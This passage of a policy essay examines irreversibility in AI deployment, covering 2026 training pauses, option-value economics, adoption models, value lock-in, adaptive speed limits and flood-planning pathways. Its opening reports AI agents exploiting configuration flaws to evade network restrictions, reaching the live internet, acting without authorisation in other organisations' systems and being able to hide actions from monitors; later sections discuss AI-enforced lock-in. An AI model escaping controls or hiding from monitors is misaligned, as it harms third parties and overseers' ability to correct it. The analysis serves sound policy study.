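| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training got limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; still on hold on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
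| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Moved from November to January | No specific incident |

In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the two weeks and restarted it on the 28th.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* traces OpenAI's September pause to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get around its network restrictions. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

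Training resumed without live internet access. If OpenAI had waited 11 days and then carried on as before, the pause would have delayed the next incident without making it less likely.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

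OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for longer than any of its training pauses. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release. In November OpenAI gave the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. That describes a postponement, and OpenAI could still release the model once it is satisfied that those standards are met.

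Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, would start at least six weeks late. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to bring the model's behaviour closer to what people intend. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

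Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead. Anthropic accepted this delay nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently slow down without such a pledge. But Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and could have shortened it if a rival had moved faster.

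These cases show that laboratories can postpone a step, sometimes to their real disadvantage. They provide much less evidence that laboratories will abandon one. OpenAI restarted its training after both pauses, and Anthropic still planned to train its next model.

### Stopping before and after release

None of these cases involved taking away a model that customers already relied on. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay left Anthropic's existing models available.

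Before release, a developer can act alone and very quickly. OpenAI has built a system that can stop output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. But it gave Cursor 76 days' notice before ending its access, even though Cursor already had substitutes. OpenAI could presumably have cut off that access in seconds too, but Cursor and its users needed time to adjust.

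Adoption also changes whether stopping is worth the cost. Suppose a fault in a model creates an expected harm of 100, and cancelling the release would cost the developer 10. Cancelling is clearly right. But if the developer finds the fault only after 1,000 hospitals have adopted the model, and each would have to spend 1 to replace it, withdrawal would cost 1,010 in total, including the developer's 10. Withdrawal is then justified only if wider use has raised the expected harm above 1,010. The developer could instead try to repair the model while hospitals keep using it, which may be better but leaves them exposed to the fault until it is fixed.

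A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer that kept the weights private can withdraw the model, but this may reduce the risk very little when similar models remain available. Each of the three laboratories, for example, could remove only 0.3 of the 2.6 points. A single decision to pause before the first such release could have prevented most of that risk.

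Stopping before release doesn't undo what a model has already done, though. The incidents that preceded the 2026 pauses arose in training and testing rather than from customers' use of a product. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI could stop the agents and repair its own systems, but it couldn't reverse what they had already done in other organisations' systems. A laboratory that treats every decision before release as reversible will therefore take some risks too lightly, especially when it gives an unreleased model access to the outside world.

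## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A laboratory or hospital that postpones a step gives up the step's benefits in the meantime. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the step is hard to undo and the people deciding will know more later. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and land worked out how much such a delay is worth.

### A deployment worth 6 and a delay worth 14

Suppose a hospital gains 10 units of benefit in the first period from deploying an AI system (the numbers are invented). In the second period, there is a 0.7 chance that the system turns out to be good and brings another 20, and a 0.3 chance that it turns out to be bad and loses the hospital 60. If the hospital can never remove the system, the expected value of deploying it now is 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 6. This is positive, so the system passes a simple cost-benefit test.

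But suppose the hospital will learn whether the system is good or bad before the second period, even if it doesn't deploy now. If it waits, it gives up the 10 from the first period but deploys only a good system, so it can expect 0.7 × 20, or 14. The simple test left out this option because it compared deploying now only with never deploying. If the hospital could remove a bad system for free, it should deploy at once, because it could expect 10 from the first period and 14 from the second, or 24 in all.

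*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea. Arrow and Fisher wrote about the development of natural areas, and Henry wrote about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. The hospital makes this mistake if it treats the second period as a certain loss of 4 (14 − 18). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done the same.

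The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For the hospital it is 14, because waiting is worth 14 if the answer will arrive and 0 if it won't. (Without the answer, deploying in the second period would lose 4 on average, so the hospital would never deploy.)

A positive option value doesn't always make waiting the best choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) found that a critic of the original theory had confused having a positive option value with waiting being best. If the first-period gain were 20 instead of 10, deploying would be worth 16 and waiting still only 14. The break-even gain is 18, the expected loss from a bad system (0.3 × 60). The second-period gain of 20 from a good system doesn't affect the choice, since the hospital gets it either way.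 *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a business should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

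### If the answer comes only from use

Now suppose the hospital can find out whether the system is good only by deploying it. Waiting is then worth 0, because the hospital learns nothing from it. A pilot at a tenth of full scale would be worth 13.2, even if the hospital could never end it. The hospital would get 1 now and an expected 14 from expanding a good system, and would lose an expected 1.8 from keeping a tenth of a bad one.

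| | Answer comes with time | Answer comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully, with no way back | 6 | 6 |
| Deploy fully, with free withdrawal | 24 | 24 |
| Wait | 14 | 0 |
| Pilot at one tenth, with no way back | 13.2 | 13.2 |

A small pilot is a good compromise only if it is informative, and this one does well because using the system for a tenth of the work is enough to reveal whether it is bad. If the hospital's chance of discovering a bad system instead equaled the share of its work that uses the system, a pilot at one tenth that found no problem would be too weak a signal to justify expanding, and the pilot would be worth only 0.6. The best first step would then be to deploy at about 78% of full scale, which is worth 6.9.

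In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second case was more common in environmental decisions, because research usually settles questions about environmental harm. Where learning does require development, they thought the right policy depends on how much development it takes. Economists who study AI have since reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about whether people have to go ahead in order to learn, and how far.

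### Learning that only takes time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, regardless of how much they use the technology.

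In the numerical example, both technologies start out equally good and the new one suits every sector equally well. A sector should switch once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. It is the product of the currently believed probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming (λ), the chance that the sector can't switch back (η), and the loss from being stuck. That loss is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and gO and gN are the growth rates of output with the old and new technologies.

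Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future by 4% a year. With these values, the equation gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

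| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The model's most surprising result is that the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for most of this time. Damage grows with the technology, and it continues forever in a sector that can't switch back. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500. Waiting a year gives up only that year's gain. The result holds only if the damage is large, according to the abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

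Adoption is slow partly because the two technologies start out equal, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new one started about 22% better and improved by 2.6% a year, the first sectors should switch after two years instead of 18, and the last after 35 instead of 43. In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a society that waits 40 years loses none of the progress. That is hard to believe of AI, since customers pay for much of its development.

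In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms would adopt technology faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. In one case, a sector that would do damage of 4 bears only 2 of it. After 30 years, 92% of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology, when 29% would be best for society.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share that has adopted it. Gans compares this with learning that needs no adoption, which he calls "lab learning".

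Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 4 per period, and the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Suppose also that laboratory work exposes harmful AI half the time. Gans's payoff equations give these shares for the first period.

| Source of learning | Best share if harm is 20% likely | Best share if harm is 27% likely |
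|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Use, if adoption is reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Use, if adoption is irreversible | 69% | 45% |
| Laboratory, if adoption is reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory, if adoption is irreversible | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is reversible, a planner who thinks harm is 27% likely should still adopt AI everywhere. This loses 0.08 on average in the first period but shows for certain whether AI is harmful. The 73% chance that it is safe is then worth 0.66 in the second period. The same reasoning supports full adoption up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if the planner learns nothing. (The formula printed in the manuscript would give 61%, because of a sign error.)

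If adoption is irreversible, a planner who adopts everywhere will discover any harm too late to avoid it. If a share x of the economy adopts, the value of learning is proportional to x(1 − x), the chance of discovering the harm times the share of the economy that can still avoid it. This value is largest when half the economy adopts, so it leads an optimistic planner to adopt less and a moderately pessimistic one to adopt more.

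The models differ more on where knowledge comes from than on caution. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that an optimist has reason to hold back when adoption is irreversible.

### How do people learn about AI's harms?

Some faults show up in tests before release, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. But tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first and later changes how its users behave.

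The colonoscopy studies fall in between. Measuring the effect of AI on doctors' unaided skill required doctors who had used AI, but each study needed fewer than 20 of them. Researchers could have learned nothing from a pilot of that size about whether mass layoffs reduce consumer spending. So no single assumption about learning is right for AI.

Waiting alone reveals very little about whether a disaster is coming. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, six months without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming from 20% to 19.6%. If a disaster would take 100 years on average to appear instead of 20, even ten years without one would lower the chance only to about 18%. The letter's better argument was that laboratories and outside experts could use the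 pause to develop shared safety rules.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell which changes it needs. By the time they can tell, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Gans raises the same problem with the design of AI systems and compares it to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later civilian reactors. He recommends funding several kinds of AI design so that there are alternatives to switch to.

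In the hospital example, the value of deploying now depends on how early the hospital would discover a fault. If withdrawing a bad system costs c, deploying now is worth 24 − 0.3c. If the hospital would discover the fault early, when withdrawal costs 10, the expected value is 21. If it would discover the fault only when withdrawal costs 50, the expected value is 9, before subtracting the harm done in the meantime. The dilemma is therefore serious when users come to depend on a system faster than they learn whether it is faulty, and mild otherwise.

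### How hard is AI to withdraw?

In the example, deploying now is better than waiting for the answer if withdrawal would cost less than about 33. The cost of withdrawing a real deployment is below such a threshold in some cases and above it in others.

Launching an online service is usually among the easier steps to reverse. The developer can switch it off, and customers can move to another supplier or go back to their old methods. The change may take them months, as OpenAI's notice to Cursor suggests, and they can't recover any data the service has leaked.

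Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in a stricter sense, because nobody can recall the copies. The harm may still fade if defences improve or newer models make the old one obsolete. Publication also makes some decisions easier for customers to reverse. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it without the supplier's permission, so it has longer to arrange a replacement.

Reorganising a workforce takes longer to undo. A hospital can advertise for triage nurses the day it drops its triage software, but the experienced ones may have retired or moved. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests that experienced people who stay may recover their old performance quickly. It is harder to make up for a shortage of people who never trained because they expected no jobs. If a hospital trains nobody for five years, it can fill the gap by hiring only if other hospitals have kept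 training.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. This claim seems too strong for classrooms and examination halls, where a school can ban the models. It is more plausible for homework, because pupils would still have them at home.

A change in who holds power may be the hardest kind of change to reverse. Hospital managers who regret buying an AI system have both the authority to remove it and a reason to do so. After a change in power, the people with the authority to reverse it are often those who gained from it and would gain nothing by reversing it, which is lock-in in the sense used earlier.

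### Could some outcomes last almost forever?

Rulers have always lost power eventually, because they die, the next generation wants different things, or rivals and new inventions upset their plans. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI might remove all of these limits, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do.

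His main example comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. In the example, a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives that AI control of the police and army, and stores copies in several places. As later systems learn and change, the government can reload the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the American constitution, in place of the Supreme Court.

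An outcome could become irreversible without a single power dominating. Two countries could build an AI to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's military systems would obey. Or technology might make territory much easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever held it first could keep it. MacAskill thinks the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to hold them this way.

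A government does not need a permanent plan at the start to keep power indefinitely. If it can hold power for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10% at every stage, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would last about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% but halves at every stage, its chance of surviving is about 81%, and adding more stages hardly reduces it. The argument therefore works only if the risk keeps falling as the stages get longer.

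*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, criticises an earlier version of the argument from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change. Software's values often change too, and it becomes harder to maintain, even though it doesn't age as people do. Immortal beings could also go on competing with each other, so immortality alone wouldn't let any of them take over. Hanson thinks a lasting takeover would require one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

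Reloading an original copy of the AI partly answers the point about changing values, because the copy can be consulted, whereas a city's founders can't. But the copy would have to judge situations that its makers never imagined, and nobody knows whether its judgements would still match their intentions. The plan also requires an AI that reliably pursues the goal its makers chose, and developers in 2026 couldn't guarantee that an AI would keep to the limits set for even a single task. That is a better reason to doubt that anyone could do this soon than to doubt that anyone ever could.

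MacAskill isn't confident that such events will occur. He guesses that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be (measured as variance) will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from data. The mechanisms are possible in principle and could cause an enormous loss, but there is little evidence about how likely they are to do so.

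Even an unlikely permanent loss can outweigh a certain gain. If the bad outcome in the hospital example had only a 1% chance, avoiding it would justify giving up the first 10 as long as the possible loss was more than 1,000. But this is a reason to wait only if people will later learn more about the risk. If they won't, the choice is between accepting the risk and refusing the step for good. Anyone who recommends a delay should therefore say what they expect to learn from it.

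### What waiting costs

In this example, the hospital that waits gives up 10 and is sure to get an answer, but a real study might be inconclusive. If the answer arrives in time with probability a, waiting is worth 14a, which is better than deploying now only if a is above about 43%.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that gain holds elsewhere, a service that screens 100,000 women a year will miss about 140 more cancers if it waits another year to adopt AI support. Some of the women with these cancers will be diagnosed later, but for others the diagnosis may come too late. The delay would harm them, while it may mainly protect future patients.

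The prospect of regulation can also slow useful work before any rule exists. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer good implants, but a regulator who counts only the months of formal delay will probably underestimate how much regulation slows useful work.

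Enforcing a delay may create its own risks. In his book, MacAskill recommends locking in some institutions now to prevent a more complete lock-in later. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could itself lock in the world's values. This objection applies much more to a world body with broad, permanent powers than to a hospital that postpones a purchase or a laboratory that releases a model in stages.

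Waiting is also tempting when someone else can test the system first. Suppose two hospitals can find out whether the system is good only by using it, and a pilot at either one would give both the answer. If one runs the pilot, it gets 13.2 and the other gets 14. Each would rather the other went first, but if neither does, both get 0. If the hospital that waits pays the one that runs the pilot 0.4, both end up with 13.6.

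## Policies for decisions taken in stages

A pilot protects people only if somebody keeps it small until the results arrive. A supplier will often want to expand sooner, because it collects the revenue while patients bear most of the harm from a bad system. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as information arrives. This policy addresses both harm to outsiders and irreversible steps.

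### An adaptive speed limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier could install a triage system in up to ten hospitals over two periods, and that no hospital can remove it afterwards. In each period, a good system benefits society by 1 for each hospital using it, and a bad one harms society by 3. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is bad. If at least two hospitals use it in the first period, the regulator will know by the second whether it is.

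| Hospitals in period 1 | Hospitals in period 2 | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 if the system is good, 2 if it is bad | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | −4 |

The regulator would like the supplier to start with two hospitals. Suppose the supplier earns 1 per hospital if the system is good and loses only 1 per hospital if it is bad. It can expect 8 from installing the system in all ten hospitals at once and 7.2 from starting with two. The regulator therefore limits the supplier to two hospitals, and raises the limit to ten only if the system proves good.

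No rule can guarantee society more than 4.8, because the supplier might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator could do no better than choose the path itself.

The speed limit guarantees society an expected value of at least 4.8, because the supplier cares at least as much about gains, relative to harms, as society does. If private bad news makes the supplier hold back, society would want it to hold back too. For example, if the supplier's own tests would reveal a bad system before launch, the supplier would install nothing in that case, and the expected value to society would rise to 8.4.

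Other rules can do better than the speed limit in particular cases. If the regulator charged 0.6 per hospital per period, a supplier that knew its system was good would install all ten at once, and one that knew it was bad would install none. This is worth 14 to society on average. But a supplier with no private knowledge that earned 2 per hospital from a good system would also pay the charge and install all ten, which is worth −4. The speed limit is the safer choice for a regulator that doesn't know which kind of supplier it faces.

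Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that a regulator would always be willing to keep. The other rules with that guarantee set the same cap but add payments below it, such as a bonus for reaching two hospitals. A supplier that privately discovered a fault after the first installation might go ahead with the second to collect the bonus. The regulator would then do better to cancel the bonus. It has no such reason to abandon the plain speed limit, so it doesn't need to be a resolute chooser.

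These results hold only if the regulator wants what is best for society, knows how large the gains and harms could be, and can see how far the technology has spread. If people can copy a model's published weights, the regulator may be unable to see this. The analysis also covers only one developer, so it doesn't show how rivals would share an allowance. If a developer is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, a cap won't make it release something useful.

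In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop safeguards, but this takes longer at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, and going slowly also gives people more time to develop the safeguards.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Writing in June 2026, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. An adaptive limit should respond to news of this kind, though one incident doesn't show that the pause would have been right.

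### Planning for the point where a policy stops working

A regulator can calculate a speed limit only after estimating the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. People planning flood defences for the end of the century often can't estimate such probabilities, or can't agree on them. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed a planning method for this situation in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). The method addresses lock-in and short-sightedness by requiring planners to work out, before they take a decision, which later steps it would leave open.

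The planners first define success, for example as no floods and at most one water shortage every ten years. They then list possible actions and test each one against many scenarios, to find the conditions under which it would no longer meet the goal. Haasnoot and colleagues call these conditions a tipping point, and the date they arrive is the action's sell-by date. The sell-by date varies between scenarios and only needs to be roughly right, such as "between 40 and 60 years from now".

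The result looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with connections to the actions that could replace it. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century, while action B would last only about five years. Action C would last in every scenario but one. A planner who looked five years ahead might choose B if it were cheap, then have to pay for another action.

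Finally, the planners choose signposts, which are the things they will measure, and triggers, which are the measured values at which they will act. They need to set each trigger at a value that leaves enough time to put the next action in place.

### The Thames plan

London's flood defences are the best-known use of this approach. The Thames Barrier, 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, and smaller barriers and gates protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). The agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a long-term plan for these defences with its partners in 2012.

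The Thames Barrier is a set of gates that the agency closes when high water would otherwise spill over the walls upstream. By early 2021 the agency had closed it almost 200 times in nearly 40 years, or about five times a year. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let more tides pass safely with the gates open. The walls must therefore be raised by the time closures would otherwise reach the limit.

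The 2012 plan set a deadline of 2065 for raising the walls. But the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a simulation that combined newer climate projections with the effects of tidal cycles and storm surges. Its results led the agency to bring the deadline forward to 2050. The agency changed only the date, not the planned height of the walls.

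The Environment Agency brought forward its decision on the future of the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Whatever it chooses has to be working by 2070, and design and construction take many years.

The Environment Agency originally favoured two options: upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new barrier at Long Reach, further downstream. When it reviewed the plan, the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar, so it kept every option open. There are now seven, according to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, and four of them have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Committing to a favourite in 2012 would have been premature. The drawback of waiting is that the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in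 the estuary is very high.

The agency has revised its dates when the evidence changed, which is encouraging, but it hasn't yet had to pay for a new barrier or persuade others to pay for one.

*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method helped win approval for the Thames plan and a similar Dutch programme. In a survey of 645 people who had attended a congress on the Dutch programme, 72% agreed that it connected short-term decisions with long-term goals. Only 47% rated its use of pathways to make later switches easier positively, though another 15% felt unable to judge. Bloemen and colleagues worked on the two programmes themselves, and approval of a plan doesn't show that it protects people better.

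Better evidence will be hard to get. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers, of which 167 contained a case study. Only 68 of those studies involved stakeholders, and stakeholder involvement doesn't mean that anyone adopted the resulting plan. The 2013 article already quoted a warning that short-term results can't prove that a planning method works. Following a single plan for decades can't prove it either unless there is a rival plan for comparison.

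### A map for one AI deployment

A hospital could draw a similar map for triage software. Suppose it defines success as missing no more urgent cases than before and being able to keep its emergency department open during an outage. The map might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Stops working when | Trigger | Next options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software suggests a priority and a nurse decides | Nurses approve suggestions without checking them | Nurses catch fewer than 80% of errors planted in practice cases | Hide the suggestion until the nurse has decided, or stop |
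| Software alone sorts patients with minor complaints | Fewer than 20 nurses can triage without it | Only 28 nurses can | Train more nurses, or go back to suggestions |
| Software sorts all patients, with a second system on standby | The standby can't take over within a day | Switching over takes more than 12 hours in a drill | Repair the standby, or return some patients to nurses |

The trigger in the second row is 28 because training takes time. If the hospital loses one qualified nurse a month and needs eight months to train replacements, acting at 28 keeps the number from falling below 20, whereas waiting until 20 would let it fall to 12. The map also shows that the managers can return from the third stage to the first only while enough nurses remain.

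A rise in missed urgent cases would take a long time to detect directly. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, the hospital would have to review about 3,500 cases to have a good chance of detecting the change, which would take about a year and a half at 200 cases a month. Bloemen and colleagues note that flood planners can need three or four decades to detect the effect of climate change on peak river flows, because the flows vary so much naturally. They mention falling summer flows in the Rhine as a possible earlier signal. For the hospital, the number of qualified nurses could be an earlier signal, because managers can simply count them.

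Triggers also need precise goals. The Dutch planners paused their work on triggers for freshwater supply because the policy goals were too vague to determine when a measure would stop meeting them. A hospital that aimed only to "use AI responsibly" would have the same problem. But some actions don't need triggers because they are easy to adjust. The Dutch protect their coast partly by adding sand each year, and can vary the amount as the sea rises. A hospital could similarly vary the share of patients the software handles, if that were easy to do.

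The sea also changes much more slowly than software. The Thames planners check their indicators every five years, but a supplier might replace a triage model several times in that period. The hospital would need to repeat its tests whenever the model changed.

### Keeping a way out

A trigger is useful only if the hospital can still do what it planned. Trained staff and regular drills help preserve that ability by maintaining skills. They also protect the hospital's bargaining position, because the hospital loses less by refusing.

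Suppose leaving the supplier would cost the hospital 50. The supplier could then raise its price by almost 50 before the hospital left. If the hospital reduced the cost of leaving to 20 by spending 10 on staff and drills, the largest possible price rise would fall by 30. The hospital could gain up to 20 overall without ever leaving, but less if competition already kept the price down.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. It is less clear how much practice without AI doctors need, because the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagreed about whether skill declined at all. Testing staff without AI is therefore safer than assuming that a fixed number of practice hours is enough. Drills can make staff look better prepared than they are if managers announce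 them in advance and hold them on quiet nights. Short-sighted managers may also stop paying for drills, as in the earlier fallback example.

Portability rules make it easier and cheaper to change supplier. Under the EU Data Act, as adopted in 2023, a customer of a cloud service can leave after at most two months' notice. The supplier must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if that isn't technically feasible. From January 2027 it can't charge for switching.

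An AI tool that a supplier runs as an online service may well fall under these rules. The hospital could then take its records to a new supplier, but probably not a model the old supplier had adapted for it, because suppliers can withhold trade secrets. The other costs of switching would remain. These rights are also less useful to customers whose supplier ends the contract, as OpenAI intended to do with Cursor, than to customers who choose to leave.

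Expiry dates counter habits and defaults, because the system stops unless somebody decides to continue it. They often change less than people expect. For example, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The hospital in the first example already made a new decision in every period and still accepted each offer, so an expiry date does little without a working fallback.

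Regulators can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

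This power deals with harms to outsiders that a developer might ignore, but it doesn't make withdrawal easier for hospitals that depend on the model. The threat of withdrawal would be more credible if hospitals using AI for critical work had to show in advance how they would manage without it.

### If-then commitments

A developer can also promise how it will respond to a danger that hasn't appeared yet. In an if-then commitment, it promises that if tests show a model can do X, it will either put safeguard Y in place before going further or stop. The laboratories' safety frameworks use this design.

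People who disagree about the risk may still be able to agree on such a rule. If a developer would lose 30 by keeping the promise, and thinks the condition has only a 10% chance of arising, its expected loss from agreeing is 3. A sceptical developer can accept the rule more easily than an immediate pause.

But if the condition does arise, keeping the promise will cost the developer the full 30. If breaking it would cost only 10 in lost reputation, the developer will break it. If the developer had earlier deposited 25 with an independent body, to be forfeited if it broke the promise, breaking it would cost 35, and the developer would do better to keep it. Without such a penalty, a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Outsiders should secure the penalty before the condition arises, while they still have enough leverage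 to get one.

The developer also has to be able to detect the condition early enough to respond. If a developer tests its models every six months and needs nine months to build the safeguard, the safeguard could be ready up to 15 months after the danger appears. A developer that isn't willing to stop in the meantime needs to set its threshold well below the dangerous level.

Outsiders also need a way to check the tests, because the developer loses money if it finds that a model has crossed the threshold. An independent evaluator can help, but only if it has access to the model and the developer can't replace the evaluator with a more lenient one.

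### Reviewing the whole sequence

All these measures can still fail if nobody adds up the risks from the individual steps. In the earlier example, each of the 15 releases passed its laboratory's test because it added only 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk. If each laboratory had to submit all five of its planned releases for a single review, the reviewer would see that together they added 1 percentage point. A reviewer who saw the plans of all three laboratories would see a total increase of 3 percentage points.

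Environmental law already contains this idea. UK regulations from 2004 require authorities to assess the likely environmental effects of certain plans and programmes as a whole, as well as those of individual projects. The Environment Agency screened its Thames plan for such an assessment when it updated the plan, according to the *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2022). A review of one stretch of wall might find little damage to the riverside, even if raising all the walls would cause a great deal.

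Reviewing the hospital's three offers together would have shown that refusing them all was better than accepting them all, and might have led to the fallback plan. In Ithaca, a public body could have asked, before the line closed, whether the railway should survive.

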